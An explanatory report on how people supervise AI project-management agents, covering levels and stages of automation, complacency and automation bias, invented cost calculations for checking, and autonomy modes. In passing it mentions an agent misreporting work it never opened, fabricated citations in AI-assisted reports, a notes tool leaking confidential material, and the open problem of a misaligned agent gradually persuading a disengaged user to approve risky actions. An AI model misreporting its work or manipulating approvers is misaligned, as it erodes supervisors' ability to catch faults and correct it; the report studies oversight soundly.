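# Levels of autonomy and the loss of human checking in the supervision of AI project agents

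## Supervising a machine that manages a project

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, the system does the work, and the person watches it and steps in when necessary. Engineers first applied the idea to aircraft, power plants and undersea vehicles. It also describes how people oversee the project agents that software companies now sell, which are language-model systems that carry out project-management work such as planning, assigning tasks, reporting and messaging. A human supervisor remains answerable for the agent's work and may review, approve, correct or stop it.

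Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have worried about this kind of supervision since the 1970s. People who supervise reliable machines often check them less over time, and they cope worse when the machine fails. It is an open question how far this applies to people who supervise project agents, and whether anyone can predict when their checking will decline.

### The supervisor's job

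Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, traced the term "supervisory control" to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. Project agents bring the analogy back to the work it came from, because the machine now produces the directions and summaries that used to pass between a manager and a junior colleague.

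The term has a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer acts on new information under a blanket authorisation from the supervisor. It detects a change, responds, detects the effect and adjusts. For example, an agent might find a late task, reassign it and check the next day whether the work has moved. In the broad sense, the computer only condenses data for display, or turns a command into detailed actions without using feedback, as when an agent drafts a status report on request. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that a supervisor may be unable to tell which of these is happening, because he or she sees and acts only through the computer.

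Their report, which came out of a two-day workshop of nine experts in 1983, breaks the supervisor's work into a five-step cycle:

1. Planning, which includes setting subgoals.
2. Instructing the computer.
3. Monitoring how it carries out the instructions, with small adjustments.
4. Intervening when the automatic process has to be overridden.
5. Learning from the experience, so as to plan better.

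Monitoring and adjusting repeat quickly, an intervention takes longer to lead to new instructions, and lessons take longest to reach the planning stage. Checking means examining the work closely enough to find a fault. It is part of the monitoring step, but the later steps depend on it, because a supervisor who finds no faults has no reason to intervene and little to learn from.

Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that a person cannot be aware of every event in a complex, partly autonomous system, and might not be able to weigh all the relevant facts even with access to them. They therefore wanted the system to alert the supervisor to conditions that need attention. They also held that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, regardless of how trustworthy it is. An operator who distrusts a sound system wastes time checking it. Operators can also rely on a system too much,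 and the two cited a 1982 finding that relatively novice operators may hand a task to a computer even when readily available evidence shows that they would do it better and faster themselves.

### What project agents do

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) gives the most ambitious description of a project agent, which it calls a "Manager Agent". The agent breaks a goal such as "write an updated quarterly report for the client" into a graph of tasks and their dependencies, assigns each task to a human or an AI worker, monitors progress, revises the graph when something changes, and keeps the client or sponsor informed. The human keeps control of the high-level objectives but leaves moment-to-moment management to the machine, which the paper calls being "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

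In this design the Manager Agent sees the task graph and the chat history, but it may not see the documents that workers produce, or their detailed logs, unless it inspects a particular task. The status report it gives its human supervisor can therefore be wrong because the agent never opened the document it reports on. Masters and colleagues tested managers built on GPT-5, a model since superseded, across 20 simulated workflows. The managers struggled to reach the goal, respect the constraints and finish quickly all at once.

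*Toward Agentic Software Project Management* (Assalaarachchi, Masood and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system that acts as a "junior" or "intern" project manager. A coordinating agent passes work to specialised sub-agents for tasks such as email, meeting notes and risk analysis. The human manager chooses among four working modes according to the complexity and risk of the task, reviews the outcomes, approves or rejects them, gives feedback, and can terminate an action at any time. The human stays accountable in every mode. This is a vision paper with no empirical evidence, so it describes the supervisor's role but does not show whether people can perform it.

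Supervisors have different roles in different commercial products. According to Microsoft's support page *Access Planner Agent*, the agent in the company's Planner software executes tasks, acts on feedback and writes status reports. Microsoft's *Execute tasks with Planner agent* tells users to review the work afterwards by leaving a comment on the output and selecting "Regenerate". Directions on Microsoft (2026) judged that this agent "doesn't manage projects", since users still set the priority, effort and duration of tasks. Atlassian's *AI agents in project management* describes earlier checks. A team can bar an agent from changing priorities above some threshold without approval, and can require a project manager to approve schedule changes before stakeholders hear of them. Mitchell's (2026) *PlanRadar launches AI agents for project workflows* reports that the agents in PlanRadar, a platform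 for construction and property projects, act automatically once triggered, without waiting for approval.

Whatever the product, the person overseeing an agent is usually also its user, who wants the work finished, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. That person has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate, and while keeping the agent's plan and earlier actions in mind. The position paper also makes the strong claim that prolonged use of AI systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires.

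### Four terms for what goes wrong

*Complacency* means checking automation less often than its actual reliability and the stakes warrant, so that failures go unnoticed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that it occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they do all day for most project managers.

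*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. A supervisor shows automation bias by approving a reassignment because the agent proposed it, without checking the developer's existing workload, or by assuming a schedule is sound because the agent raised no warning.

*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening in a system, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Access to information does not guarantee it. In *Bulldozers in the Forest*, the blogger paddo (2026) described a project on which agents wrote to a shared tracker that everyone could read, including the outside vendor. The tracker grew to hundreds of tickets and thousands of discussion threads, and nobody could say whether the project was on track. The example illustrates the problem clearly, but one practitioner's story does not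 show how common it is.

*Out-of-the-loop performance loss* means that people handle a failure more slowly or less well because the machine had been doing the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic statement of the underlying problem, argues that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator, who is still responsible for abnormal conditions.

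The four terms overlap. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, the psychologist Wickens sorted them by which part of situation awareness is lost. People who stop looking at the process, or who act on advice without looking at the data behind it, lose perception. This loss covers both complacency and automation bias. People who look but do not understand what the automation is doing lose comprehension, and they intervene wrongly, too late or not at all. Wickens calls the two losses together out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity.

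### Three ways for oversight to fail

Suppose a person has to approve an agent's work, and the agent emails a client to promise a feature for Friday even though a task that the feature depends on has slipped by a week.

The supervisor may not look. The email appears with an "approve" button, the previous thirty were fine, and the supervisor presses it.

The supervisor may also check carefully and still miss the fault. He or she reads the whole email and finds it polite and well organised, but nothing in it reveals that the other task has slipped. This supervisor is not complacent by the definition above, and being told to be more vigilant would probably help little.

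Or the supervisor may see the fault but be unable to repair it. The date is plainly wrong, but the agent has rebuilt the schedule several times since the supervisor last worked on it by hand. Finding a date the team can meet now takes days, and the client is waiting.

People often use "losing the human in the loop" to describe several different failures. A supervisor may not open an email, may read it but lack the facts to judge it, or may have forgotten how the schedule fits together. A rule that forces the supervisor to open every email addresses only the first of these.

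### A worked example

The following case and its figures are invented. A project agent serves a ten-person software team and produces status reports, task reassignments and client emails for one supervisor.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Items the agent produces | 40 a day |
| Time to check one item | 6 minutes |
| Share of faulty items | 1 in 100 |
| Share of the faults present that a check finds | one half |
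| Cost of a missed fault | 5 hours of work |

Checking everything would take 4 hours a day, half of a normal working day. In a five-day week the agent produces 200 items, of which 2 on average are faulty. A supervisor who checks all 200 spends 20 hours, finds one fault and misses the other. Until the missed fault comes to light, the agent appears to make one error in 200 items, half its true rate. If Sheridan and Hennessy were right that perceived trustworthiness governs behaviour, even the most diligent supervisor is acting on an overestimate of the agent's reliability.

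On these figures, checking every item takes more time than it saves. Assuming for simplicity that a fault takes no time to fix once the supervisor has found it, each check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 5 hours, or a minute and a half, but takes six minutes. With no checking, the team loses 2 hours a day to faults. With full checking, it loses 1 hour to faults and spends 4 hours on checking. Checking every item would break even only if 4 items in 100 were faulty, or if each missed fault lost the team 20 hours.

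So a supervisor who skips most checks is not necessarily complacent, because complacency means checking less than reliability and stakes warrant. But even when checking isn't worthwhile on average across all tasks, it can be worthwhile for some of them. If a wrong client email leads to 40 hours of apologies and rework, checking an email saves 12 minutes on average and takes 6, so a supervisor who skips the emails along with everything else is making a mistake.

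The three failures enter this calculation at different places. Let *c* be the share of items the supervisor checks and *d* the share of faults that a check finds. Then:

hours lost to missed faults per day = 40 × 0.01 × (1 − *c* × *d*) × 5

A supervisor who skips checks lowers *c*, and one who checks but misses faults lowers *d*. Starting from full checking, halving either one raises the daily loss from 1 hour to 1.5 hours, so you can't tell from the loss alone which has happened. The only difference is that the supervisor who misses faults still spends 4 hours a day checking. Being unable to repair a fault doesn't change *c* or *d*, but it undermines the assumption that a fault causes no loss once it is found. If each fault still loses 2.5 hours after it is found, the average check saves 45 seconds instead of a minute and a half.

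### The question in testable form

The autonomy level, the agent's reliability and the supervisor's workload might each help predict when checking declines. In the example, each can change independently of the others. The team could raise the autonomy level, which researchers have traditionally graded on a ten-level scale, by letting client emails go out without approval. The fault rate could drop from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, or the supervisor could take on a second team. A useful prediction would specify which of these changes lowers *c*, by how much, and after how many days or items.

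Easy measures of how much a supervisor checks are misleading. A log with 40 approvals a day looks the same whether or not the supervisor read the items. Better evidence comes from planting known faults and counting how many the supervisor catches, or from recording whether the supervisor opened the schedule behind the email. Asking supervisors how far they trust the agent is a poor substitute. Wickens noted that the correlation between trust and actual dependence is positive but often low, because people rely on automation they distrust when they are overloaded or when the company requires it, and do by hand what they could safely delegate if they enjoy the task. This is in tension with Sheridan and Hennessy's view that perceived trustworthiness determines what operators do, and it suggests that workload may matter independently of trust.

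The best-known prediction in the field is the "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), which holds that as a system gains autonomy and becomes more reliable and robust, its operators' situation awareness falls and they become less likely to be able to take over. This gives a direction but not the threshold or date that the question needs. It also concerns awareness and takeover, which are related to checking but distinct from it. Because the prediction has autonomy and reliability rising together, a study based on it could not show which of them caused the harm.

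A fall in checking also has to be compared with how much checking the team requires and how much the agent's fault rate justifies. When a team removes the approval step for emails, the supervisor checks fewer emails, but their vigilance may be unchanged. And if the agent in the example improved to 1 fault in 1,000, the average check would save nine seconds. A supervisor who then checked less would be responding sensibly to a better machine, unless the rare remaining fault was of the 40-hour kind.

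## The scales of automation and what they measure

A team that lets its agent send client emails without approval has raised the *level of automation*, which is how much of a given function the machine performs without the human. Testing whether human checking falls as the level rises requires a way to compare how automated different arrangements are. The best-known scale comes from work on underwater robots.

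### Ten levels for one decision

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could operate undersea vehicles, and especially their mechanical arms, from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, and going further would seriously risk their lives. Remotely controlled vehicles could take over some of the work, but they sensed little in cloudy water and their arms were slow and clumsy compared with human hands. Nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do such jobs alone. The most promising course was to add modest computer assistance and leave the planning and larger decisions to people.

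A system from the same MIT laboratory shows the size of task involved. An operator could program an arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it 180 degrees and pulled. If the resistance was above a set level, the nut was still attached, and the arm went back and turned it again. Otherwise the job was done and control returned to the operator, who could also take over at any point by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

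The 1978 report set out the possible divisions of labour in a three-page table. Later writers usually condense it to ten lines, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues pointed out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). The middle column below paraphrases the condensed list, and the right-hand column applies it to deciding who should take over a late project task.

| Level | Division of labour | Reassigning a late task |
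|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help | The supervisor works out who is free and makes the change |
| 2 | The computer presents all the options | The agent lists everyone who could take the task |
| 3 | The computer cuts the options to a few | The agent shortlists three people |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option | The agent names one person |
| 5 | The computer acts on its recommendation if the human approves | The agent makes the change when the supervisor clicks "approve" |
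| 6 | The computer acts unless the human vetoes the action in time | The agent makes the change at 3 p.m. unless the supervisor objects |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the human | The agent makes the change and sends a notice |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the human only on request | The agent makes the change and explains it if the supervisor asks |
| 9 | The computer acts, and decides whether to inform the human | The agent reports only the changes it rates as important |
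| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the human | The agent runs all assignments and ignores the supervisor |

Levels 5, 6 and 7 are the important ones for a supervisor who is meant to review an agent's actions, and they differ in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. At level 5 the action waits. At level 6 it goes ahead when the time runs out, and at level 7 it has already happened.

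Suppose the supervisor of the invented software team is ill for a day. At level 5 the agent's 40 items wait in a queue. At level 6 or 7 the agent carries out all 40, including any faulty ones. The supervisor can reverse a bad reassignment the next morning, but can't unsend an email to a client.

The three levels also differ in what they record. Level 5 at least produces a click for every item, but at level 6 a proposal that the supervisor studied and accepted looks the same in the log as one they never opened.

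The wording of level 6 has changed. In the original table the computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it", whereas the condensed list gives the human "a restricted time to veto". A restricted time may be too short for a busy supervisor to check every proposal. If one check takes 6 minutes and ten proposals arrive together with a 30-minute veto period, a supervisor who drops everything else can check only five, and the other five go ahead unexamined. Johnson and colleagues observed that a person can stop an action in time only by watching the computer while it works, yet the diagram for this level includes no function for stopping it.

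### What a level leaves out

The 1978 table breaks each level into elementary functions: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. Checking is not one of these functions, so a level defines the supervisor's power to intervene but not whether he or she looks at anything first.

The level of automation also doesn't specify what information the supervisor sees. Johnson and colleagues proposed that designers list what the human and the computer each depend on the other for at every step. At the approval step, the human may depend on the computer for the proposed action, the reasoning behind it and some indication of confidence. For example, two agents at level 5 might each propose reassigning a late task. One shows its supervisor only a developer's name and an "approve" button, while the other also shows each developer's workload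 and the tasks that depend on the late one. The second supervisor has a much better chance of catching a bad reassignment.

A level also does not measure competence. Johnson and colleagues distinguished two meanings of autonomy, self-sufficiency (how far a machine can work without help) and self-directedness (how free it is from outside control). At level 6, a machine may be able to do the entire task and still be entirely under human direction. When a team moves client emails from level 5 to level 7, only the agent's freedom changes, and it still writes the same emails with the same faults.

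The original table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Researchers have since applied its levels to whole systems and teams, and Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected. Applying the levels this way is a problem because almost any machine can be called fully autonomous if its task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues gave the example of the driverless cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race sponsored by the US military's research agency. The cars were "fully autonomous" on their set course, but might have been far from autonomous on a trip to buy groceries.

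So a project agent has a separate level for each kind of decision, not one level overall. An agent might send reminders at level 7 but only recommend budget changes, at level 4. An average level of 5.5 wouldn't describe how it handles either task.

### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, one system may alert staff to abnormal symptoms, another may combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, a third may recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump may deliver it. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a computer can make the diagnosis by itself and leave the choice of treatment entirely to the doctor. The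 ten levels of 1978 mostly describe the third stage, selecting an action.

The 2000 model was also meant to help designers decide what to automate, and how far. After choosing a stage and a provisional level, the designer first asks how the choice will affect people's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. The designer then considers secondary criteria, such as how reliable the automation is and how serious a bad outcome would be. An agent that replans accurately could still be a poor design if its supervisor no longer understands the schedule. This approach depends heavily on evidence, because the designer has to know or guess how a given stage and level will affect people.

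In an invented case that one might code, a developer misses the deadline on Wednesday for a payment component that the team needs for Friday's release, and the team has to replan.

| Stage | What replanning requires | Who does it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Finding out what is late, who is free and what the team promised the client | The agent reads the tracker, calendars and emails | High |
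| Analysing it | Working out which other tasks slip, and whether Friday is still possible | The agent recalculates the schedule and shows the result | High |
| Selecting an action | Choosing whether to move the date, drop the component or add a developer | The agent recommends one plan and the supervisor approves or rejects it | Middle (5 of 10) |
| Carrying it out | Updating the tracker and telling the team and the client | The agent does all of it after approval | High |

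A vendor could truthfully describe this agent as one that changes nothing without human approval. The profile shows that the supervisor approves changes without having taken part in the two earlier stages. Suppose the developer has told a colleague over lunch that the component needs two more weeks, but the tracker still shows two days. The agent recommends moving the release to Monday. The plan follows correctly from the data, so the supervisor could read it several times and find nothing wrong. To find the fault, the supervisor would have to go back to the first stage and ask the developer.

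Now suppose the supervisor collects the estimates by talking to each person and enters them for the agent to use. The approval step is unchanged, at level 5, but this supervisor probably knows about the two weeks before the plan arrives. A study that recorded only the approval setting would treat the two arrangements as the same.

### Degree of automation

Profiles are more informative than a single number, but they are harder to compare. To ask whether *more* automation leads to worse supervision, researchers need to rank them. *Degree of automation* is a ranking that counts both higher levels and later stages as more automation. It has three rules, which apply when everything else is equal:

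1. A higher level at the same stage is more automation.
2. A later stage at the same level is more automation.
3. It follows that a system with both higher levels and later stages, or more stages, is more automated.

The second rule has a practical basis, although it isn't obvious that choosing a plan is "more" than analysing a delay. Automation of a later stage usually comes on top of automation of the earlier ones, so an agent that recommends a plan has normally gathered and analysed the data for it as well.

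We can see what the rules can rank by writing each profile as four numbers, in the order of the stages, with 0 for manual, 1 for a low level and 2 for a high one.

| What differs | System A | System B | More automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) | B, by rule 1 |
| Stage only | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | B, by rule 2 |
| Both, in the same direction | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | B, by rule 3 |
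| Both, in opposite directions | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | No answer |

In the last row, System A might be an agent that forecasts the effects of every delay by itself and leaves the response to the supervisor. With System B, the supervisor forecasts the effects and the agent lists possible responses. System A is automated at a higher level and System B at a later stage, so the rules don't give an answer.

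Determining which system is more automated requires knowing how much one step in level counts at each stage. Suppose a step counts for *a* at the analysis stage and *b* at the selection stage. System A then scores 2*a* and System B scores *b*. Rule 2 requires only that *b* is larger than *a*, so System A is more automated if *b* is one and a half times *a*, but System B is if *b* is three times *a*. Wickens and the other researchers who set out the rules had no confidence that anyone had measured such values or could measure them.

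This limits which comparisons between project agents make sense. When a team stops requiring approval for new plans and changes nothing else, the agent in the replanning case goes from (2, 2, 1, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 2), and rule 1 ranks the two settings. Two rival products often cannot be ranked, because one may analyse more while the other acts more. The cleaner test of whether autonomy reduces checking is therefore to follow the same agent and supervisor through a change of setting, holding reliability and workload steady.

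Even rule 1 is open to doubt. Johnson and colleagues questioned whether the levels form a true order, and gave the example of a computer that filters the options for a person who has no other way to learn them. The scale ranks supplying options as less automation than selecting one. But if the agent offers a choice between releasing on Monday and releasing on Tuesday, and never mentions dropping the payment component, it has already made the main decision at level 3, though the supervisor who picks Tuesday may well feel in charge.

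### Whether the scales predict anything

Airlines had a similar difficulty applying levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quoted the 2013 findings of a US aviation working group. Several airlines' policies had at first defined levels of automation as a simple, rigid hierarchy. After using these policies in training and in flight, the airlines concluded that the hierarchy did not exist. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer independently, in many combinations that can't be ranked from less to more automated. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation, without defining it as a level.

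The finding carries some weight because it comes from organisations that had a reason to make the levels work. It shows that a single ladder worked poorly as an instruction for pilots, but not that pilots supervise equally well under every combination. The four-stage model avoids part of the criticism because it never required a single ladder. But Jamieson and Skraaning argued that with enough separate scales, researchers end up describing each situation individually and lose the general predictions that designers wanted.

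Their second, more anecdotal example comes from a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling. A software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger said that an industry group had been reviewing the levels over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson, who was there, checked that he had understood correctly, the architect confirmed that the group considered the concept unfit for designing drilling automation. This is weak evidence, but it comes from the people the scales were supposed to help.

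Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, objected to the idea of dividing up work between people and machines. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", after the lists that engineers have used since the 1950s to allocate tasks. The lists are based on the assumption that a machine can take over one piece of work without changing the rest. Dekker and Woods argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so deciding "who does what" misses the real effects. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines can get along together.

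Replanning illustrates their point. A supervisor who rebuilt the schedule by hand had to telephone people, and learned from the calls who was ill, who was bored and which estimates were too optimistic. Once an agent does the replanning, the calls stop. Developers may start to write their updates for the agent, and the supervisor has the new job of judging the agent's proposals. The profile records that the agent now acquires the information, but not the loss of the calls or the supervisor's new job.

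This criticism is only partly fair to the 2000 model, however. Parasuraman and colleagues stated that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, which is why they made the consequences for people their first test. The disagreement is over whether designers can use a grid of stages and levels to predict those changes. Jamieson and Skraaning thought not. They cited a 1985 warning that methods for allocating tasks depend on large amounts of data on human performance, which did not exist and probably never would. Three decades later, they wrote, researchers still largely lacked the data.

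While planning for highly automated nuclear plants, they also had to consider whether operators should deal with many separate agents or with one that represents the rest, and whether one crew member should talk to it privately or in front of the others. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels. A team that adopts project agents faces both questions. The second could easily affect checking, since colleagues who can see the exchange may notice a fault that the supervisor missed.

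David Kaber of North Carolina State University was the chief defender of the levels in this exchange. EE World Online's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reported that his paper opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on the subject. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, who were arguing against him, Kaber conceded that individual experiments conflict, that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that descriptions of levels have little value for design if nobody can connect them to observed performance. He still wanted to keep the levels because they are convenient and designers have nothing better, and he hoped that more finely graded versions would predict more. He also pointed to the car industry, which has adopted a six-level scale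 for automated driving. Writers on AI agents have since produced their own level schemes.

His critics replied that a convenient model with poor predictions is little help in a safety-critical design, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a theory that doesn't work. They also noted that the driving scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in the car's movement. The critics have the stronger argument on prediction. A scale's popularity shows only that people find it convenient for describing machines, and Kaber was still only hoping for finer gradations. But the point about convenience also has some merit, because without some way of describing the settings, a researcher couldn't state the claim that approval at level 5 leads to more checking than notification at level 7.

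Wickens has defended a narrower use of degree of automation. He and his colleagues used it to rank two or more systems within the same experiment, to see whether better performance in routine work comes with worse performance when the automation fails. The ranking doesn't have to cover every pair of systems, so an autopilot without an automatic throttle and an automatic throttle without an autopilot can remain unranked. This use does need evidence that the trade-off is real, and Jamieson and Skraaning dispute whether the 2014 meta-analysis that found it applies to expert operators. If the trade-off holds for project agents, a team that drops the approval step can expect its supervisor to cope worse with failures, but it can't calculate how much worse, or how soon, because a ranking has no units.

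## Autonomy modes for project agents placed on those scales

The ten levels of 1978 describe how much the computer does, while newer schemes for AI agents more often describe what the user still does. Researchers have based four working modes for project agents on one of these newer schemes. Coding those modes on the older scales shows when the supervisor can check in each mode.

### Five roles for the user

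In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) defined an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to work without its user. They treated this as a design choice, separate from ability. An agent that scores very well on tests still has little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every step. To illustrate, they gave one agent with fixed tools a single request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and varied only the user's role.

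| Level and role | What happens in the example | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports when asked | Manages the planning, and starts or approves each action |
| 2. Collaborator | The user edits the agent's draft plan, and the two divide up the tasks | Can take over the agent's work at any point |
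| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which topics to explore further | Can give detailed feedback and request changes |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off on a consequential action | Can set the conditions under which the agent must ask |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its activity log | Has an emergency off switch |

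Feng and colleagues listed rubber-stamping by inattentive approvers as an open problem. They also asked how an agent could reliably recognise a consequential action, and how to stop a misaligned agent from gradually persuading a disengaged user to approve risky actions. But under their levels, as under the 1978 levels, a user who approves without reading anything still counts as an approver.

The roles may also be hard for users to apply to themselves. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, piloted them for a survey of software developers. Participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

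### Four modes for a project agent

Assalaarachchi and colleagues adapted the first four roles to project management. They left out the observer role because they did not foresee fully autonomous project management in the near future.

In *AI-assisted mode*, the human leads and the agent supplies data analysis or suggestions on request. This mode is for complex, strategic work such as project planning, negotiation and mentoring.

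*Human-AI collaborative mode* is for work that needs the whole team, such as estimating effort or choosing tasks for the next sprint (a short development period). The agent might go through past project data, propose tasks and estimate how long they will take. People are involved throughout and are supposed to treat the agent as one more contributor.

For emails, reports and other documents, the supervisor can choose *supervised-AI mode*. The supervisor explains what is wanted. The agent then writes a draft, asks for feedback from time to time, and sends the final version once the supervisor approves it.

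*Guided AI-autonomy mode* gives the agent the most freedom and covers simple, low-risk jobs such as meeting notes and reminders. The supervisor gives detailed instructions at the start, the agent does the job, and the supervisor reviews the outcome.

The coding below is this report's own, because Assalaarachchi and colleagues did not place the modes on the ten levels or the four stages. It is based on one typical task for each mode.

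| Mode and task | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting an action | Carrying it out | Level (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted: project planning | Low | Middle | Low | Manual | 2–4 |
| Collaborative: sprint planning | Middle | Middle | Low | Manual | 3–4 |
| Supervised-AI: client email | High | High | Middle | High, after approval | 5 |
| Guided AI-autonomy: meeting notes | High | High | High | High, before review | 7 |

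The AI-assisted and collaborative modes rank almost the same on both scales, because in both the agent makes suggestions and people act on them. In practice, they differ in how many people see each suggestion, which neither scale measures. In collaborative mode, any developer in a sprint-planning meeting can object if the agent underestimates a task, whereas in AI-assisted mode a manager working alone has to notice the mistake. The collaborative agent also does less than its name implies, since Feng and colleagues' collaborator carries out tasks of its own.

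A published mapping gives similar results for agents that only make suggestions. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) devised five autonomy levels in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* and matched them to ranges on the 1978 scale. A "suggestive assistant" falls at levels 2 to 4, and a "delegated executor", which carries out assigned tasks, at 5 to 6. The second range doesn't distinguish an agent that waits for approval from one that goes ahead unless somebody objects in time.

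### Asking before the act or after it

Supervised and guided mode differ mainly in when the human checks the agent's work. In supervised mode, the client email waits for approval. For guided mode, Assalaarachchi and colleagues counted note-taking as successful if the agent starts taking notes by itself and shares them with all attendees after the meeting. The attendees may therefore already have the notes when the human reviews the "final outcomes". The description is ambiguous, though, because the supervisor can also "approve or reject" the result. If the notes had to wait for that decision, guided mode would belong at level 5.

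Assalaarachchi and colleagues called guided mode "somewhat similar" to the approver role of Feng and colleagues. This is confusing because an approver signs off on consequential actions before they happen, and it is supervised mode that requires this kind of sign-off. Assalaarachchi and colleagues modelled supervised mode on the consultant instead.

The two arrangements also take very different amounts of the supervisor's time. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, but Assalaarachchi and colleagues wanted humans to oversee all outcomes in guided mode. Suppose 30 of the invented team's 40 daily items are notes and reminders, and only 2 of those 30 are consequential. At 6 minutes a check, the approver spends 12 minutes a day on them and the guided-mode supervisor spends 3 hours. A supervisor without 3 hours to spare will skip some of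 the reviews, even though guided mode requires them.

### How tasks get their modes

Supervisors are supposed to choose the mode by the task's complexity and risk. Complexity is how hard it is for a human or an agent to meet the task's requirements, such as creativity, expertise, social skills and effort. Risk is how uncertain the outcome of delegating is and how much that outcome matters. As either rises, the agent gets less autonomy and the human does more. The rule is flexible, so a manager could move the planning of a small, simple project from AI-assisted to collaborative mode.

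This rule does not account for the supervisor's likely attention. It leaves out how many outputs the supervisor already has to review, how long it is since the agent last made a visible mistake, and whether the supervisor could recognise a fault. The scheme of Hasan and colleagues has a similar gap. It makes an agent's autonomy depend on the task, the collaboration pattern and the context (such as the development phase and the regulations).

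This matters most for guided mode, where the rule puts the simplest and least risky tasks. Many of these tasks are frequent, so the supervisor is expected to review every output in a long series of similar ones, nearly all of them fine.

Meeting notes are a good test because Assalaarachchi and colleagues gave them as an example of a simple, low-risk task but also listed an incident in which they went wrong. After a Zoom meeting, the transcription tool Otter.ai reportedly leaked part of a confidential company discussion to people who were not meant to see it, and business deals were called off. The researchers named sharing notes with the wrong people as a risk, and they advised against making note-taking fully autonomous because of concerns about accuracy and privacy. But a final review could not have prevented this leak if the tool had already shared the transcript.

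A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the timing matters. Suppose that 1 set of notes in 100 contains something confidential, that a leak causes 40 hours of work, and that a check catches half of these cases.

| When the supervisor checks | Average loss per set of notes |
|---|---|
| Never | 24 minutes |
| Every set, before the agent shares it | 12 minutes |
| Half the sets, before the agent shares them | 18 minutes |
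| Every set, after the agent has shared it | 24 minutes |

For this kind of fault, a supervisor who approves half the notes unread in supervised mode still does more good than one who reads every set in guided mode. The general formula uses *c* and *d* as before, for the share of items checked and the share of faults that a check finds:

average loss per item = *p* × *L* × (1 − *c* × *d* × *r*)

Here *p* is the chance of a fault, *L* is the loss it causes, and *r* is the share of that loss that finding the fault can still prevent. When the check comes before the act, *r* is 1. *r* is close to 0 after a leak, but it may be nearly 1 after a reminder with the wrong time, because the agent can send a correction.

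One incident can't show how often such leaks happen, and "low-risk" may fairly describe most meeting notes. But the rule rates whole tasks, even though writing up a meeting and sending out the notes are separate actions. The agent could do the writing at level 7 and the sending at level 5. Notes of a daily team meeting also carry much less risk than notes of a talk with investors.

Errors can also get through when a person has to approve the work beforehand. The paper's examples for supervised mode include a $440,000 report with fabricated references, for which Deloitte gave the Australian government a refund, and court documents that cited invented cases after two US judges' offices used AI in preparing them. A rule based only on complexity and risk would have put both in the right mode, but people who could have checked the documents still released them with the errors.

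### Whether people choose modes this way

Assalaarachchi and colleagues had no empirical evidence for their proposal yet. They planned to survey practitioners and interview some of them, then build a prototype and try it with a software team. No results from that work appear to be public as of early December 2026. *Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation* (2026) comes closest to a study of the intended users. Ten project managers at one large software organisation answered its questionnaire, and the findings suggest that trustworthy use depends mainly on managers' own judgement, and much less on new formal practices.

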